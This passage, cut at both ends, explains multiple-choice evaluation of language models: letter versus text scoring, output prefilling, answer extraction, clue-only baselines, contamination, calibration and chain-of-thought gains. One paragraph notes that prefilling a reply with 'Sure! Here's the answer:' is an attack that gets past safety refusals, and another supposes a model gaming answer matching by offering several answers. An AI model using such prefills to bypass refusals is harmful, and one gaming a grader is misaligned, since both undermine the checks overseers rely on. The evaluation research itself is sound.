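| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-7b | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

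The two methods can give similar accuracy even when many individual answers differ, so comparing only their accuracies can miss most of the disagreement. Llama2-7b-Chat gains only 6.1 points when scored by text, although its letter and text disagree on half the questions. Gains and losses cancel in the average, so the letter could be right and the text wrong on anywhere from none to almost 23% of the questions. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because *Look at the Text* gives Llama2-7b-Chat's text accuracy as 43.1% instead of 41.0%.

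All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of them newer. Human annotators read 1,000 responses to questions from a corrected version of MMLU and noted which option each chose. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Letter scoring's agreement with the annotators was 74.7 when the prompt didn't restrict the answer's format, 90.4 with solved examples and 94.1 when the prompt asked for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If the answers are spread evenly over four letters, these values correspond to mismatches on roughly 19%, 7% and 4% of the questions. Average accuracy without a format restriction was again similar, at 58.3% by letter and 59.7% by text.

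So the mismatch persists in newer small models, but it is much smaller when the prompt makes a bare letter the natural reply. These results don't show how large it is in today's leading models.

### Four ways to get a mismatch

One model in Wang and colleagues' tests was told to give only a single letter, but it began its reply with "Sure! Based on the information provided" and named option C a few words later. Its first token was therefore "Sure", not a letter. Gemma-7b usually started by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models started with a space, so *Look at the Text* also read the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. This made the letters slightly more stable when the prompt changed, but still less stable than the text answers.

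Training to follow instructions can make such openings almost fixed. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Google's Gemma4-31B-it gave a single opening token 99.5% of the probability on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced the model to start with other tokens, its written solutions were correct about as often. The first token of a free response can therefore mostly reflect style.

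Each question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios" describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong. Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer any of the 895 questions, so its text accuracy was zero. Letter scoring cannot record a refusal, so it assigned the model an answer to every question. The refusals also gave the text answers a perfect score for selection bias, because recall was zero for every letter.

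The first letter in a model's response may be a word rather than its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that starts "A possible answer could be C". The first token, "A", is a valid label, so the response would pass a check that the model produces a letter, even though its answer is C. "I" can cause the same problem on tests with nine or more options.

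The most probable letter can be copied from the prompt. When the format example ended in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat's most probable letter was C on about 85% of the survey questions. When the prompt told the model to start with a letter, the figure was only 32.1%. The text answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the letters and the text answers shifted towards A and B.

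### Writing the start of the answer for the model

If the model tends to open with a phrase, the tester can write that phrase for it, which is called output prefilling. The tester adds a few words, such as "The correct option is:", after the marker that opens the model's turn at the end of a chat prompt. The model then continues as if it had written those words, and the tester reads the next token. Prefilling takes no extra training and almost no extra computing time.

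Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 14 benchmarks. They also tried adding an instruction to the question that told the model to answer only with one of the options. Besides the usual letter accuracy, they measured how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter. These are some of the results on MMLU:

| Model | Letter accuracy: plain | Letter accuracy: with instruction | Letter accuracy: prefilled | Top token is a letter: plain | Top token is a letter: prefilled |
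|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Gemma-2-9B always began its answer with "The", and prefilling more than doubled its score. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the gains from prefilling ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The extra instruction helped Gemma-2-9B nearly as much on MMLU but lowered Mistral-Nemo's score by seven points, so it is less dependable than prefilling.

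Prefilling doesn't always produce a letter. Phi-4's top token was still not a letter on more than half of the MMLU questions, and on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, prefilling reduced Ministral-8B's share of valid letters from 94.3% to 71.5%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct, when given a prefilled opening, put less than 0.01% of its probability on bare numbers that would count as valid answers.

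The main objection to prefilling is that it changes the situation the test is supposed to measure. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, where starting the model's reply with "Sure! Here's the answer:" can get it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Prefilling the "moral scenarios" questions might well turn Llama2-7b-Chat's refusals into letters, but a user who asked the same questions would still see refusals. Prefilling also makes the model answer at once when it might have explained its reasoning first. That is acceptable in a test of direct answers, but it makes the result a poor guide to normal use.

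The wording of the prefilled phrase can also affect scores. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten phrasings and found that MMLU scores had a standard deviation of less than one point for every model. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices, Gemma-7B scored 64.3% with the default phrase and 70.4% on average across the ten, compared with 77.5% without prefilling.

Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled letters with full responses, using other language models to extract the chosen options from the responses. The accuracies were often similar, but full responses did noticeably better on MathQA and ARC-Challenge when Llama-3.1-70B extracted the answers. As with Llama2-7b-Chat, similar accuracy doesn't show that prefilling recovers the same answers.

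### Can letters the model wouldn't write show what it knows?

When a model refuses or opens with another word, scoring by letter ranks tokens that the model would not have produced. The ranking may still reflect what the model knows. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was a letter in only 9.5% of cases without prefilling. In the remaining cases, the highest-ranked letter was correct about 63% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On the science test SciQ, the same model's highest-ranked letter was correct 97.1% of the time, although its most probable token was a letter in only 2.4% of cases.

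Ranking the four letters by probability can also understate what a model knows. Gemma-2-9B scored 31.8% on SciQ by letter without prefilling and 98.3% with it. The model could clearly identify the right options, but the order of the letters at the position where it was about to write "The" reflected very little of that knowledge. This may be because a letter's small probability at that position depends on how often it starts a sentence, as "A" often does.

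Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a case in which the model was answering a different question from the one asked. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would get the question right, allowing only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave nearly all its probability to the letter A and about five trillionths to the five numbers together. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line.

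The scoring software renormalised the five tiny probabilities and returned a forecast anyway. Guo and colleagues measured the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a correctly answered question gets a higher forecast than a wrongly answered one. The average over three Qwen3 models was 0.49, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they prefilled the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62.

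But the ranking can still be useful when the total probability on the permitted answers, which Guo and colleagues call option mass, is low. They also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the Qwen3 models typically gave "True" and "False" together at most about one part in 20 million of their probability. Even so, comparing the probabilities of the two words separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.86. Low option mass is therefore a warning sign, and a tester has to compare the ranking with known answers to find out whether it means anything.

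A model that refuses the "moral scenarios" questions scores zero when graded on its text but higher when graded on its most probable letter. Random letters would score about 25%, so this gap alone doesn't show that the model knows the answers. To show that, the letters would have to be correct well above 25% of the time on the refused questions, and stay correct when the options are reordered. Even then, they would show only that the model can identify the expected answers, not that it would give them to a user.

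### The space before the letter

Letter scoring also depends on whether the software compares the tokens for the bare letters or the tokens that join each letter to the space before it. The tester can add a space after "Answer:" in the prompt and compare the bare letters, or leave the space out and compare the tokens that include it. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found both conventions in published work and tested them on 15 models.

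| Model, MMLU without solved examples | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

All 15 models did better when the letter token included the space, 13 of them by a statistically significant margin. Including the space also changed which model came first, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, it changed Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by more than 11%.

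The better convention joins the space to the letter, even though the option list usually contains the letters without a space. A tokeniser normally does the same when it processes "Answer: D" as a whole, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is unusual input for the model. With the labels 1 to 4, the problem disappeared in Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokeniser always separates the space from the digit. After a chain of thought, the same model's accuracy no longer differed significantly between the two conventions.

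A missing space at the end of the prompt can also make the most probable next token something other than an answer. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, the chat formats of Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B left out the final space, and both models' most frequent next token was a space. When the researchers added the space, the models produced a digit instead. They therefore recommend inspecting the last characters of the finished prompt and checking that each option still starts with a different token.

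### Errors in reading the text answer

A program must extract the chosen option from a text answer, and it can make mistakes. Molfese and colleagues compared two kinds of program against human annotators. The first searches for fixed patterns such as "The answer is C". When the answer format was unrestricted, this search found no answer in 5.5% of responses to the corrected MMLU, and in 8.2% when the model reasoned step by step. Counting these cases as wrong lowers the score of any model with an unusual writing style.

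The second kind is a language model trained to extract answers, such as xFinder. The larger of its two versions agreed better with the annotators, with a kappa of 95.8 for unrestricted answers, but its kappa fell to 89.7 for responses with step-by-step reasoning. The annotators agreed with each other on those responses with a kappa of 97.0.

Some responses have no clear answer to extract. In one example, a model wrote that most Venus figurines came from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". In another, it called each of four options correct. The annotators marked such responses as invalid, while xFinder tended to pick a letter. To test this weakness, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer and 1,000 that supported several answers. The larger xFinder rejected 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second. These rates don't show how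 often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers created the responses to cause it.

An extractor may also answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder deliberately ambiguous responses that did not choose any option. On one version of this test, the larger xFinder model picked a letter for 58.9% of the corrected MMLU questions, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. A model that answers vaguely could therefore get credit for the extractor's knowledge. A text-based score needs a sample of responses checked by hand, just as a letter score needs a check of the most probable token.

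### When the two should agree

If the most probable token is a letter and the software always picks the most probable token, the written answer can differ from that letter only if the letter is part of a sentence, as in "A possible answer", or if the model changes its answer later in the response. The top letter and the written answer should therefore agree closely when the prompt calls for a bare letter and the model stops after it. *MORABLES* (2025), a test on the morals of fables, reports that the first generated token and the highest-ranked letter gave the same results in this setting. When the software samples tokens at random, a letter with a 60% probability appears in about 60% of responses, so repeated written answers can differ from the top letter and from each other.

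The text answer is the appropriate measure of deployed behaviour, such as whether a medical chatbot recommends the right treatment. The tester should use the same instructions and settings as the real product and count refusals separately, because users will see them. The letter probabilities directly measure how a model ranks the options before it writes anything, provided the tester also reports the option mass and the exact tokens. This ranking applies to one position after one prompt, and a few prefilled words can change it.

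A tester who wants to save compute by using letter scores instead of text answers can first measure how often the two disagree. With full responses to 300 randomly chosen questions and a mismatch of 5%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model like Mixtral from one like Llama2-7b-Chat, but the result applies only to the prompt format and the kind of questions in the sample.

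## Does a correct letter show that the model solved the question?

A model that answers B to the planet question may know that Mercury has the shortest year. It may also have guessed, ruled out the weaker options, followed a clue in their wording, or recalled the letter from a copy of the test in its training text. Testers can't tell from one answer how the model reached it, but they can vary the prompt and measure how accuracy changes over many questions.

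| Route to the correct letter | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Rotate the options and compare average accuracy with chance | Accuracy near chance means no demonstrated knowledge |
| Elimination | Show the options one at a time and ask whether each is correct | If the model also accepts wrong options, it has only narrowed the choice |
| Clues in the options | Leave out the question | Accuracy above chance means the options give something away, not that the model relies on it when it can see the question |
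| Recall of the test | Keep the question but make all the options identical or blank | Accuracy above chance means the model has probably seen the question with its letter |

### Guessing and elimination

The correction for chance also gives the share of correct letters that are lucky guesses. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options. At 60% accuracy, it knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses another 13.3% correctly, so 22% of its correct letters are lucky. That share is 78% at 30% accuracy and under 4% at 90%. A correct letter is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge when the model's accuracy is low.

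Elimination takes some knowledge. A model that knows only that Mars and Jupiter are farther from the Sun than Venus and Mercury can drop the first two, guess between the other two, and be right half the time. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave partial credit for this. They showed a model the question with one option at a time and asked whether the option was correct. If the model accepted the right option along with others, it scored one divided by the number it accepted, so accepting both Venus and Mercury earned 0.5. If it accepted only wrong options, it scored zero. If it rejected every option, it scored 0.25, the average score from guessing at random among four options.

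### Accuracy without the question

The simplest test for clues is an options-only baseline, in which the tester deletes the question and asks for an answer from the lettered options alone. Balepur and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, using 5 to 25 solved examples that also had no questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent letter. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points more than it would have with that strategy. Larger models generally did better with the options alone.

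Some of the clues are in single options, and others appear only when a model compares options. To separate the two, the researchers also showed the models each option alone, without the question. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. Humans wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of a single ending can reveal whether it is correct.

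A model trained to find such clues does much better. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The last column below shows the results after the usual correction for chance.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for chance |
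|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 18.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 26.7% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 82.7% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 90.7% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, which makes guessing harder, but a language model wrote many of the extra wrong options, and these are easier to spot. In one of its chemistry questions, nine options give an entropy change in joules per kelvin, while the correct one is just "0". GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to remove questions with such clues. It was harder than HellaSwag for models that only received a prompt, but not for a trained model.

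These figures describe the benchmarks, not the models people test on them. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Even that score doesn't show what the model does when it can read the question, since it may then ignore the clues. The difference between a full score and an options-only score doesn't measure knowledge either, because a model may well know the answers to questions it can also guess from clues.

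Balepur and colleagues recommend a better design, which pairs each question with a nearly identical one that has a different correct answer. If "shortest year" becomes "longest year", the four planets stay the same but the correct answer changes from Mercury to Jupiter. A model that always picks Mercury from these options will get one version right and the other wrong. Giving credit only when both answers are correct would therefore remove all credit for answers chosen from the options alone.

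### A decision tree for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions. In its original multiple-choice version, each question has one correct option and several wrong ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 of the questions and found that two rules could answer most of them correctly without using the question.

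The first rule eliminates any option that implies another one, since only one can be correct. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine. Two of its options credit miracles and Jesus, and both imply a third, which says only that it can be done, so the rule leaves the third option and "No". The second rule picks the odd one out, because the wrong options are often paraphrases of one another. The decision tree uses whichever rule leaves fewer options and guesses among those.

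With the rules applied by hand, the tree would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 80.8% for the best model result at the time. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in how the first rule was applied, so the 79.6% may be slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, still without the questions, the tree scored 66.6%.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom had helped create TruthfulQA, replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one correct and one wrong option per question. They also pointed out that the multiple-choice test originally used option-text scoring, with no list of options in the prompt. The weakness appeared when other testers began to show all the options at once, which let models look for the odd one out.

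Evans and colleagues argue that models had not exploited the clues much, because scores on the two versions correlate closely and nearly all models did better with two options. The second point is weak evidence, since guessing alone scores 50% on the new two-option version. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and uses clues to get 45% of the rest right, twice the chance rate. It would score 67% on the old version and 70% on the new one, even without any clues.

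The new version of TruthfulQA also contains clues to the correct answers. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 83% accuracy on it without seeing the questions. The wording of the answers may partly explain this score. According to *judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project page, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

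### Is it cheating to infer the question?

A model that does well without seeing the question may have inferred it from the options. One ARC question is about what scientists look for when identifying possible impact sites of large meteoroids. The options are carbon deposits, volcanic materials, strike-slip faults and bowl-shaped craters. Given only these, LLaMA-2 generated a question about the possible results of an asteroid impact on Earth and chose the craters, which required some knowledge of geology.

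Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question that fit the options and then answer its own question. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as when the models saw only the options. When the researchers replaced the model's question with an unrelated one from the test, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written.

The researchers then read some of LLaMA-2's questions. In 50 cases where it had chosen the correct option, 43 of its questions were answerable, and 42% of those 43 had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where it had chosen a wrong option, none of its questions had the same meaning as the original. In a separate sample of 100, 28 questions matched the original and 57 were answerable but different. A person who answered those 57 questions would have scored 29.3% on the original items. Balepur and colleagues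 take this as evidence that even the non-matching questions pointed towards the right option, but with so few cases, luck could easily explain the score.

They conclude that a model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a surface trick, though inferring the question can't explain all such successes. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it's supposed to show that the model knows some geology, the crater answer is evidence of that, while choosing the longest option isn't evidence of any knowledge of the subject. If it's supposed to show that the model can answer the question when a user asks it without options, neither method is good evidence. An options-only baseline can't distinguish the two methods, so testers have to look at individual questions or use paired ones.

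### Recall of the test

Benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training text, which is called contamination. To check whether contamination could explain their results, Balepur and colleagues kept the questions but changed the options so that they gave no clue to the original letter. In one version, all four options were the correct answer (for example, A, B, C and D were all Mercury). In another, the labels had no text after them, and in a third there were no options at all. The model could reliably give the original letter only if it had memorized it.

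The models beat the most-frequent-letter baseline in only one case, and barely. In the other experiment, none of the matching questions that LLaMA-2 wrote repeated the original word for word, which also suggests that it wasn't reciting the originals.

This check catches only a model that has memorised the letter. It would miss a model that remembers that the answer is Mercury but not that it was option B, even though that model would still answer the real test from memory. It would also miss a model that saw the test with its options shuffled, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge. A negative result therefore rules out only one kind of contamination for the four models in the study, all released by early 2024, and doesn't apply to newer models. Using questions written after a model's training data was collected is a safer way to exclude recall.

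Recalling an answer from the test isn't very different from recalling it from an encyclopedia, because in both cases the model has learned a fact. But contamination means we can't infer how well the model knows the whole subject from its score on a sample of questions, since a model that has memorised 100 chemistry answers may know very little other chemistry.

### Taking the options away

The most direct way to test whether a model can answer a question without options is to leave them out. This makes grading difficult, because "Mercury", "the planet Mercury" and "the one closest to the Sun" can all be correct answers to the same question. Chandak and colleagues solve this with answer matching, in which a second language model checks whether the tested model's written answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the question itself.

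They measured how well different methods agree on which responses are correct with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders agree on 80% of responses and each marks half of them correct, they would agree on 50% by chance, so π is 0.6. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, a program can check free-form answers by fixed rules. Chandak and colleagues used that check as the standard and tested Qwen2.5-7B in several ways:

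| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
|---|---|
| Option-text scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately, all judgements must be right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |

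Most of multiple choice's disagreements (85%) were problems where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options.

Two of the researchers hand-graded four models' responses to questions with answers in ordinary language, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. The best of the matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even small ones came close. Multiple-choice grading agreed with the human graders far less. Removing the options from the GPQA-Diamond questions changed the models' ranking and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points across the models, with the best model scoring about 60%.

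Multiple choice measures an easier task than writing the answer, so the low agreement doesn't mean that it grades badly. The model did choose the right option, and Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice measures test performance reliably. The models in these comparisons could reason in writing before answering, so the results don't show how far a single-token score would overstate free-form ability. A tester could measure this by asking for a short answer with no reasoning before it and matching that answer against the reference.

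Many questions have no single answer without their options. One ARC question asks which option is a fact about penguins. Without the list, thousands of answers would be right, and almost none would match the reference answer, that penguins can live in freezing climates. Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to filter MMLU-Pro for questions that make sense without options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. Human graders then rejected 307 of the 800 they checked. The remaining questions leaned towards science and engineering, with far fewer from law, psychology and history. So if a tester compares the filtered free-form test with the complete multiple-choice one, part of any change in the models' ranking may come from the change of subjects.

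Test writers can avoid this by asking more specific questions or listing several acceptable answers. A model might also manipulate answer matching, for example by giving several answers at once to raise the chance that one matches. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with answer matching would stand out.

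### Does the letter's probability reveal a guess?

Letter scoring gives a probability as well as a letter, and testers might expect a model that is guessing to spread its probability more evenly. Whether they can rely on this depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the letters it gives a probability of 70% are correct.

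The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups the questions by the probability the model gave its chosen letter, finds the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In an invented example, three models choose the same letters on 100 questions and get 71 right, but give those letters different probabilities.

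| Questions | Correct | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 (95%) | 95% | 99% | 71% |
| 30 | 21 (70%) | 70% | 95% | 71% |
| 30 | 12 (40%) | 40% | 80% | 71% |
| ECE | | 0 | 21.1 points | 0 |

Model 1 is calibrated, and a tester who keeps only the letters to which it gives a probability of 95% gets 38 correct answers out of 40. Model 2 is badly overconfident, but it still gives higher probabilities to the answers that are more likely to be correct. Model 3 has a perfect ECE because it gives every answer a probability of 71%, which happens to equal its accuracy, but a tester can't use those probabilities to tell which answers are guesses. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a tester can separate knowledge from guessing.

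Early results for base models were encouraging. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on MMLU and many other multiple-choice tests. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples, but worsened when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above". They consider it crucial that the model sees the options, because otherwise different wordings of the same answer would compete for probability and distort the results.

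Calibration can also vary greatly between models of the same kind. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the answers to which it gave a similar probability.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often damages calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error rose after this training. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in models trained with human feedback, but found that adjusting the temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax, largely repaired it. In the first planet example, a temperature of 2 lowers B's share among the four letters from 64.4% to 45.5% without changing the order of the letters. This adjustment can help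 Model 2, whose probabilities are too high but in the right order, though it can't help Model 3.

Later work suggests that many assistants are closer to Model 3. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured letter probabilities in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers, using MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not that letter was correct. The calibration error was much larger on GSM8K and GPQA, which need several steps of reasoning, than on MMLU. Letter probabilities are therefore least dependable on multi-step questions, where a tester who allows no written reasoning would most want to spot guesses.

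The kind of post-training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses was worse calibrated than both the base model and the one trained on example responses. However, it measured calibration using the meaning of sampled answers, not letter probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration partly to the tests. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for accuracy end up rewarding confident guesses.

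Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show how the model got its answer. If the correct ending in HellaSwag nearly always has a recognisable style, a model that chooses by style can give that ending a probability of 95% and be right 95% of the time. The probability can help to separate confident answers from random guesses, but it doesn't show whether the model knew the subject or used a reliable clue such as style.

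### Why progress is hard to predict

Developers would like to use small models to predict how well a larger one will do. They can quite accurately predict training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, from the amount of computation. Multiple-choice accuracy has been much harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace this difficulty to the incorrect answer choices.

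Suppose a model gives the correct option, Mercury, a probability of 40%. If it splits the remaining 60% evenly among the other three planets, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it gives all 60% to Venus, it answers incorrectly. Mercury's probability is the same in both cases, so forecasting that probability isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The correct option is certain to be chosen only if its probability is above 50%.

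A larger model can also assign a higher probability to the right answer than a smaller one does and still answer incorrectly. If the probability of Mercury, the right answer, rises from 30% to 40% while that of Venus rises from 25% to 45%, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. An answer can likewise become correct because a wrong option lost probability, even if the right option's probability stayed the same.

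Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the score correlated with training compute at each step from raw probability to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option over the whole vocabulary had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they renormalised over the available options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

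A smoother score has the same problem if it also depends on the wrong options. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and a perfect answer (one for the right option, zero for the others). It tracked computation no better than the renormalised probability did. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that the right option's probability over the whole vocabulary was the more useful signal for small models.

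Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the effect either, because the average probability on wrong options doesn't show whether any one of them is more probable than the right option. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation grows, which gives some hope for such forecasts. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. The models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether option-by-option forecasts would work for much larger models.

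## What changes when the model may reason before it answers?

The planet question needs one remembered fact, so a model has little to gain from writing out its reasoning before it answers. It has more to gain on (17 × 6 − 2) / 4, because each step after the first needs the previous result. How much a chain of thought adds to a score therefore depends heavily on the questions.

### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

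Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared a chain of thought with direct answers. They found 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons. On average, written reasoning added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks together, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

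Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Reasoning before answering raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the harder MATH problems, but little or not at all on questions about common sense, reading comprehension and school science.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out to find out why written reasoning helps. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney's count of 48 people is 20% too high, and the task is to find the(true) number, n. The plan is the equation 1.2 × n = 48, and carrying it out means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short program and then either answer at once, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a Python interpreter. Most of the gain came only when the models also wrote out the intermediate results, and in most settings the interpreter did better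 still. This fits the limits of a single forward pass, which has little room for long chains of dependent steps.

MMLU contains both mathematical and non-mathematical questions. Sprague and colleagues found that up to 95% of the total gain from written reasoning on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Looking for an equals sign is a rough way to detect mathematics, and it depends partly on what the model writes, so a tester can't use it to decide in advance which questions need written reasoning.

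Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared answering directly with reasoning first, on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, their harder version of it. To make MMLU-Pro, they removed 5,886 easy questions, added science and mathematics problems, and raised the number of options to as many as ten.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, CoT | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
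| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Part of the contrast comes from how much room there was for improvement. GPT-4o already answered 87.2% of MMLU questions correctly without reasoning, so reasoning could have added at most 12.8 points. But Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B had plenty of room to improve on MMLU and still lost accuracy when they reasoned first, which suggests that the kind of question matters too.

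These results predate models trained specifically to reason before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) compared 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with and without reasoning. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test in 285 subjects. Where the API had a reasoning setting, they compared "none" with "medium", and for the other models they used two different prompts. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test (the paper's introduction gives 27).

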